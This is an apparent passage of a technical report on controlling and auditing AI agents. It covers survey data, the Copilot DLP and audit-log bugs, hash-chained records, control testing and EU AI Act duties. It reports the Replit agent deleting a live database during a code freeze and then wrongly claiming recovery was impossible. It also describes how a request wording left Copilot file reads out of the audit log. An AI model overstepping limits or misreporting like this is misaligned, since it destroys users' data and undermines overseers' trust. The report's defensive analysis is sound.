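| Grant Thornton | Agents may not make fully autonomous, high-stakes decisions without human review | 95% |
| Vanson Bourne | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
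| EY and Oxford Economics | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |

The top three rows can all be true of one company. Suppose its support agent looks up opening hours on its own but needs approval for every email and record change. The company has an agent that acts without a person, people approve most of what that agent does, and people review every high-stakes decision. A headline writer could cite this company as an example of either reckless autonomy or excessive caution.

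The 95% and the 41% are harder to reconcile. Perhaps a "material" decision is less serious than a "high-stakes" one, or some companies review an agent's decisions only after it makes them. The two surveys also asked different people.

In all these surveys, executives and managers describe controls that someone else usually configures. Help Net Security notes that the Vanson Bourne figures reflect what managers believe is running. Even when a person does approve each action, that person may not read the request. In the larger EY survey, 62% of respondents said capable human judgment covers most or all of their agents, but only 23% said they apply it consistently to every agent.

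### Written policies and working controls

According to Neely, 98% of the companies in the smaller EY survey have a formal AI governance policy, but 26% cannot detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. The true share is probably higher, because a company that fails to detect an unauthorised agent has no reason to doubt its detection. Any of the controls in the earlier sections could fail to stop such an agent, because its calls may never reach the policy engine.

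The survey also found that 47% had bypassed their governance processes, which Neely says they did to meet a deployment deadline. Gonzalez (2026) reports the same figure in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*. The figure doesn't show what people skipped, so it could include both a company that postponed a committee meeting and one that connected an agent to customer records without any review.

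Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 459 respondents for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). It found that 64% of organisations had AI in production but only 27% had technically enforced data loss prevention (DLP) rules made for AI. Such rules are closer than written policies to what a policy engine does. However, a respondent may call a rule "enforced" because the setting is switched on, without having tested whether it works.

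Small differences in wording also affect these results. Kiteworks found that 30% had formally deployed an AI kill switch, while 65% in the larger EY survey said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. An administrator who can disable the agent's account might answer yes to EY and no to Kiteworks.

### Between 36% and 99% had an incident

In the larger EY survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year that required intervention or remediation. EY included wrong actions that a control had blocked before they did any harm, and it did not measure severity. The 99% could therefore include both a company whose engine blocked one bad email and a company that lost its customer database.

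Surveys that define incidents more strictly report lower figures. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) covers a survey by OneTrust, a vendor of governance software, in which nearly half of respondents reported an incident where AI systems or agents took unapproved actions. Neely gives 36% for AI incidents with material negative effects. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll of 500 leaders in the US technology industry, gives 45% for confirmed or suspected leaks of sensitive data through unauthorised AI tools. Employees caused those leaks by using outside tools, so the poll provides little evidence about agents that a company runs itself.

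In the larger EY survey, only 6% of organisations had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. Of those that reported a wrong action by an agent, 77% stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the other organisations that reported one.

Six per cent of 1,754 is about 105 organisations, so chance alone makes the 15-point difference uncertain by at least eight points either way. Self-reporting could also bias the difference in either direction. An organisation that doesn't monitor its agents will miss some harmful actions and may believe it stopped them all, which would make the real difference larger than the reported one. But an executive who overrates the company's monitoring will probably also overrate its success at stopping mistakes, which would create a difference where none exists. EY acknowledges that the answers are self-reported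 and that the comparison does not prove cause.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

Early in 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents, summarised emails that it should have ignored. Companies can label an email as confidential and use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from processing it. Such a policy is a deny rule on what the assistant may read, like a rule that keeps a customer record out of an agent's context.

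*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February, which attributed the failure to a "code issue". Copilot was picking up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The issue did not appear to affect other folders.

Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, confirms that the summaries appeared even where customers had labels and DLP policies in place. Willing, in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, quotes an administrator notice in which Microsoft admits the same. An administrator who checked the settings would have found nothing wrong. In terms of Anderson's reference monitor, the policy was sound but the check did not always run.

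Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* includes a statement from Microsoft that the affected emails were ones the user had written, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, the harm was narrower than some headlines suggested. But a company may also use confidentiality labels to keep certain text away from an AI system, whoever reads the answer, and the control failed to do that.

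Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". The policies customers had written were unchanged, but Copilot did not follow them in two folders. The company fixed the fault with a configuration update for enterprise customers worldwide.

beSpacific's *Microsoft Says Bug Causes Copilot To Summarize Confidential Emails*, an extract from a BleepingComputer report, dates the first detection to 21 January, and Office 365 for IT Pros says that customers reported the problem that day, but the fault may have begun earlier. Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers the fault affected, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*. A plausible explanation for the two folders is that Copilot retrieved their contents through a different part of the code that lacked the check, but this is a guess.

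A company could have found the fault by putting a labelled test message in every folder and asking Copilot about each one. Testing only the inbox would have missed it. The support agent would likewise need a test for each tool, because its engine might check `send_email` but not a newer tool that forwards a whole ticket.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, posted publicly that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission.

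The agent was supposed to get Lemkin's approval before running the command, but this requirement existed only as text in the conversation. No software enforced it, and the agent had the access it needed to delete live data. A policy engine that held every destructive database command for approval would have stopped this one, however the model interpreted the freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said that this should never have been possible. The agent had told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and announced work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. The separation is the stronger fix because an agent without access to the production database cannot delete it by mistake.

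The deletion and the missing barrier are well established, but why the model issued the command is not. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, which is poor evidence of the cause because the same model generated that explanation.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

One confirmed incident is enough to prove that a control can fail. Estimating how often it fails also requires the number of times it worked, which incident reports almost never include. The number of published failures depends on four things:

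`published failures = actions × failure rate × share noticed × share published`

Suppose one product handles 10 million actions a year and fails once in a million, or 10 times. Its customers notice half of those failures and publish a fifth of the ones they notice, so one report appears. Another product handles 100,000 actions a year and fails once in a thousand, or 100 times. Its customers notice a tenth of those failures and publish a tenth of the ones they notice, so one report appears. The second product's failure rate per action is 1,000 times as high, but each product has one public report.

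Failures are also more likely to be published if they are visible or occur in widely used products. Copilot showed confidential text to the person who had written it, and many companies use it, so somebody was likely to complain. If a single company's masking rule stopped working and its support agent sent identity numbers to the wrong addresses, the staff might not notice for months, and they would then have little reason to tell anyone the law did not require them to inform.

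Companies have even less reason to publish a successful block. When the engine stops the support agent's email, no customer loses data and no journalists ask about the incident. Breach notification laws generally apply only when data has been exposed. A public account of the block could also help attackers by revealing what the detector recognises.

The company may not know whether blocking an email was correct. The recipient might have been the customer's accountant, and the reported injection might have been a false alarm. If the company counted every blocked email as a prevented attack, blocking legitimate emails would make the engine look more effective.

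## Audit records and what they can prove

Months after the support agent proposed its email, the company may have to explain to the customer, an auditor or a court what happened to it. By then developers may have changed the policy and replaced a detector, and nobody will remember one email among thousands. From stored records alone, an auditor should be able to find out:

- what the agent proposed, and for which task
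- what the detectors found, and which versions were running
- which version of the policy applied, and which of its rules matched
- what the masking software changed
- who approved the action, and what that person saw
- whether the action took place

### A complete record with no secret in it

Suppose this version of the company's policy holds an email after an injection finding instead of denying it, and masks identity numbers and access keys. A reviewer accepts the masked email four seconds after it appears on her screen. The record could look like this:

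```
{
  "record_id": "call-20419",
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:11Z",
  "agent": "support-agent-3",
  "task": "reply to ticket T-5582",
  "action": {
    "tool": "send_email",
    "recipient": "outside address, first seen in ticket text",
    "original_call": "hmac:9f41c2...",
    "final_call": "hmac:d07be8..."
  },
  "findings": [
    {"detector": "injection-check 4.2", "label": "likely injection", "score": 81},
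    {"detector": "pattern-scan 7.0", "label": "ID number", "field": "body", "count": 1},
    {"detector": "pattern-scan 7.0", "label": "access key", "field": "body", "count": 1}
  ],
  "policy": {
    "version": "sha256:51ac07...",
    "matched": ["hold-injection", "mask-id-number", "mask-access-key"],
    "decision": "hold"
  },
  "masking": [
    {"label": "ID number", "method": "redaction", "count": 1},
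    {"label": "access key", "method": "redaction", "count": 1}
  ],
  "approval": {"approver": "staff-12", "answer": "accept",
               "shown": "final_call", "seconds": 4},
  "outcome": {"status": "accepted by mail server", "server_id": "m-88213"}
}
```

The record omits the identity number, the key, the customer's name and the recipient's address. An auditor can still see that the reviewer took four seconds to approve an email with a likely injection, and may want to ask her why. The two values that begin with `hmac` are keyed hashes of the call before and after masking. If a copy of the email turns up later, someone with the HMAC key can check whether it matches.

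The software should write the audit record in stages. The policy engine stores its decision before the call runs, then adds the approval and the outcome as separate entries with the same identifier. If it wrote everything at the end, a crash just after the mail server accepted an email would leave no audit record of the sent email.

*Correctover Conformance Shape (CCS)* (Wang, 2026) proposes signed receipts for tool calls that record the verdict separately from the outcome. The outcome can be confirmed, dispatched, indeterminate or unknown. "Unknown" covers a call that a crash interrupted before the software stored a result. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that expires on 27 February 2027.

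### What three systems record

The published field lists of three systems from the earlier comparison of policy engines all leave out part of this information.

| Information | AIP | ai-tool-guard | ACS telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed arguments | Yes, preferably redacted | No | No |
| Findings | DLP pattern and number of matches | Only the tool's risk level and categories | Names of detectors, not their results |
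| Policy version | No | No | Policy identifier |
| Matching rule | Only a rule that the call failed | All matching rules | Reason code, if the policy gives one |
| Masking | Pattern and action, in a separate entry | Names of redacted fields | That a change occurred, not the values |
| Approver | No | No | No dedicated field |
| Result of the call | No | No | No dedicated field |

AIP keeps the most content because it logs the arguments of each call and only advises developers to redact sensitive ones. However, its entries can be hard to connect to calls. The sample entry for a masked cloud key gives the pattern and the number of matches but not the tool or session, so if several calls are running at once, an auditor has to match entries to calls by time. The proxy computes a hash that identifies the policy version but puts it in the agent's identity token, not in the listed log fields.

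The record in ai-tool-guard's *Decision Records* has twelve fields, none of which holds the arguments, although the home page advertises "full argument snapshots". The library passes the record to the company's logging code before the tool runs, and adds the names of redacted fields only afterwards. A log written as soon as the record arrives would therefore lack the redactions, although the sample log in *Complete Audit Trail* includes one. The library also checks the rate limit after the policy decision, so a record with the verdict "allow" may belong to a call that never ran.

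ACS makes the opposite choice to AIP. According to Agent Governance Toolkit, its telemetry omits tool arguments, model output, detector results and the values that a transformation inserts by default. A company could send such a log to an outside monitoring service at little risk. Denials caused by an engine fault start with `runtime_error:`, so an auditor can distinguish them from denials under a rule. But the auditor could not tell from the log why a detector had flagged the support agent's email. A policy's author can add such details in an optional evidence field. ACS does not interpret that field, so if the author copied the identity number into it, the number would presumably appear in the log.

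Docker's *Audit record reference* includes a version number for the record format, which helps an auditor read old entries correctly after a field's meaning changes.

A company also has to decide what happens when a log write fails. In ai-tool-guard's example code, a failed write produces an error message and the action goes ahead unrecorded. An attacker who filled the disk could then act without leaving a record. The library waits for the logging code to finish and passes on its errors, so the company could make a failed write stop the call instead. That seems right for `send_email` but excessive for a search of opening hours.

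### Hash chains and signatures

After a complaint, the reviewer might want to change "accept" to "refuse" in the log. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable, because each record's hash covers both its own data and the previous record's hash:

`hash(n) = H(hash(n − 1), data(n))`

AEGIS, the engine from the test with 48 attacks, keeps its records in such a chain. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which nobody would want to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function. Each record contains one word. Add up the positions of its letters in the alphabet (A = 1, B = 2 and so on), add 37 times the previous hash, and keep the last three digits. The email's three entries are HOLD (39), ACCEPT (48) and SENT (58), and the chain starts from zero:

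```
HOLD      37 × 0   + 39 =     39   hash 039
ACCEPT    37 × 39  + 48 =  1,491   hash 491
SENT      37 × 491 + 58 = 18,225   hash 225
```

The reviewer now changes ACCEPT to REFUSE, whose letters add up to 74. A program that checks the log computes 37 × 39 + 74 = 1,517 and gets the hash 517, which does not match the stored 491. If she replaces 491 with 517, the third record's hash should be 187, but the log still has 225. To make the log pass the check, she has to recompute every hash from the edited record to the end.

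The toy function is far too weak for real use. The letters of DENY also add up to 48, so it would miss a change from ACCEPT to DENY. By contrast, nobody has yet found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Even with SHA-256, a person who can write to the whole file can change a record and recompute the rest of the chain. Digital signatures prevent this if that person does not have the private key, which the logging service uses to sign each record. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A keyed hash is weaker because whoever can check it can also forge it. The first software for Wang's design used keyed hashes, while the draft specifies Ed25519 signatures. The draft's receipts also include a hash of the rules and the policy version, so changing a receipt to show a different policy would invalidate its signature.

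### What a valid chain can hide

If the reviewer deletes the last entry, SENT, the remaining two still form a valid chain with valid signatures. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to somebody outside, which is called anchoring. If its auditor received the hash 225 at three o'clock, the auditor can tell that a log ending at 491 is incomplete. Entries written since the last anchor remain unprotected. The ai-tool-guard guide advises copying the log at the end of each day to storage that nobody can alter, which also leaves up to a day's entries unprotected.

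A signature also cannot prove that an entry is true. An attacker who controls the logging service can record REFUSE when the reviewer accepts, and sign the entry correctly. Only a source outside the attacker's control, such as the mail server's log, would contradict it. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) would forbid calling a record independent evidence if the party it is meant to check can rewrite it. A separate process name or signing key is not enough to establish independence.

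Abak's proposal, another individual Internet-Draft, expires on 8 March 2027. It deals with instructions such as "stop" and "revoke", and separates facts that logs often merge. Suppose the company decides to revoke the support agent's access, sends the instruction, and the mail proxy receives and applies it. Evidence of one step does not prove that the next one happened. A confirmation from the mail proxy is also no evidence about the proxy for customer records. A missing confirmation proves little either way, since the proxy may have obeyed and its confirmation may have been lost. In that case, Abak would have the software record only that no confirmation arrived by the deadline.

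The hardest gap to notice is an event that the software never logged, because nothing in the chain is out of place.

### The Copilot audit-log gap

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes left file accesses out of its audit log. This fault was separate from the 2026 one involving confidential emails. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should show which file it opened. Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed the gap on 4 July. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that he could cause it at will by asking Copilot not to link to the file. heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry. An employee about to join a competitor could have read files through Copilot without leaving a record of which ones.

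Korman found the fault by accident while trying to generate log entries to test his own company's software. Other users may well have caused gaps unknowingly, but he had no figures on how often. His conclusion that the log of any organisation with Copilot licences is "probably wrong" therefore goes further than his evidence.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told Korman that it would complete the fix on 17 August. It said it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers did not have to install anything. It also said it had no plans to inform them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also lists the lack of notice as a reported claim. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

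Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports an outside test of the fix. Its author asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit record contained the files Copilot had consulted. The test used a single prompt, so other wordings might still have left a gap in the record.

A hash chain would not have revealed the fault, because an entry without a file name still has a valid hash. A customer who never heard about the fault may take a file's absence from an old log as proof that nobody opened the file. Even when the log works, investigators can make a similar mistake if they search only for `FileAccessed` events, because Copilot's accesses are recorded as `CopilotInteraction`.

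### Testing the controls

Korman discovered the gap by performing a known action and looking for its record. A company can do this deliberately with dummy secrets. It invents a customer with an identity number, creates an access key that opens nothing, and has the agent try to email the number and the key to an address the company owns. The company should then check that the engine stopped or masked the values, that the record contains the right findings and rule, and that the security team received any alarm the policy calls for. The dummy key needs a realistic prefix and length, or the detector may ignore it. The company should repeat the test with every tool and several wordings, since the gap in Copilot's log depended on how the user phrased the request.

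Dummy secrets test only the paths that somebody thought of. A broader check is to measure coverage:

`coverage = actions with an engine record / all actions the tools carried out`

If the mail server's log shows 1,000 messages from the agent and 970 have a matching engine record, coverage is 97%. The other 30 either bypassed the engine or went through it unrecorded. The total has to come from outside the engine, and here it counts only the messages on one mail server, so it would miss any that a script sent through a different server. Abak similarly warns that a list of enforcement points can be complete for one check and still omit a path that the agent could use.

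The company should also have people read some of the actions that the engine allowed. Suppose the engine handles 10,000 calls a day and wrongly allows ten. A random sample of 200 calls includes each of the ten with a probability of 2%, so the chance of finding at least one is:

`1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18`

If all ten are among the 500 calls that send something to an outside address, a random sample of 200 of those calls has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. The company should still sample some of the other 9,500 calls, because it may be wrong about which calls are risky.

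Before changing its policy, a company can replay old calls to see what the new version would have decided. The `simulate` function in ai-tool-guard's *Policy* takes a list of recorded calls and returns a verdict for each without running any tools. If the old and new versions disagree on 80 of 10,000 calls, people have to examine only those 80.

Replay requires the arguments of each call, which ai-tool-guard's decision records do not contain, so the company has to capture them separately. If it captures only the masked versions, the replay should use the stored findings, because a second scan would miss whatever the masking removed. Detectors based on language models may also return a different result the second time. Swiftward, whose maker advertises exact replay for fixed rules, therefore stores the model's version, input and output.

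A monitor-only trial avoids some of these problems because it uses live calls. In this mode, AIP marks calls that the new rule would have blocked as `ALLOW_MONITOR`, so the company can count them and check whether blocking them would have been right. But the rule provides no protection during the trial and, as with replay, the company does not learn how the agent would react to a refusal.

### Evidence against keeping little data

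More data helps both investigations and replay, but a log of every email and lookup is in effect a second customer database. Under data-protection law, companies should generally keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Even a log without message texts can contain personal data. According to ai-tool-guard's guide, the field for user attributes may include email addresses and roles.

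Replacing the identity number with its plain hash does not solve the problem, because anyone with the log can try all billion possible numbers, as with the hash of an approved call. At ten million hashes a second, this takes 100 seconds:

`10^9 / 10^7 = 100`

If a log stores plain hashes of identity numbers, an attacker can hash every possible number and use that one list to reveal every identity number in the log. Adding a salt, a random value hashed with the number, forces the attacker to repeat the search for each record. If the salt is in the log too, each search still takes only 100 seconds. Using a secret key stored elsewhere in the hash prevents the search. An access key with 40 random characters has too many possible values to try, so even a plain hash would hide it.

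Hash chains make deletion difficult. If a company removes a customer's name from a chained record, the check fails as it would after a forgery. The company can avoid this by keeping each email's text in a separate encrypted store and putting only a keyed hash of it in the chain, with a new random key for each email. When the company deletes the text and its key, the chain stays valid and the remaining hash reveals nothing. The company could then keep the texts for, say, 30 days and the records for a year, but after 30 days an auditor could no longer read what the reviewer had approved.

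More detailed records also create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if the records show Copilot opened a file while preparing an answer, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file, even if Copilot looked at it only briefly. A company that logs everything its support agent reads would face the same risk.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires records and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only answers support tickets would usually fall outside both groups. If it also decided who could get credit, it would probably be high-risk.

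| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

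*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help identify risks and support monitoring. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not mention policy versions, matching rules or hash chains. A company could comply with a log that an administrator can edit, as long as the log makes the system's operation traceable.

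The six months are a minimum, and other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change the period, according to Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Deployers may have to suspend a system that presents a risk. They must report serious incidents first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to guidance from the AAI Institute.

Article 14 is the part of the Act closest to a policy engine's approval step. It requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, but it does not require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A record with the approver's name would show that somebody gave an answer, but the four-second response in the support agent's record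 would cast doubt on whether the oversight was effective.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the wording of any of the four articles. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms.

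These rules apply to systems on the market or in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. A company that starts using a recruitment agent in 2026 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to meet them. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.
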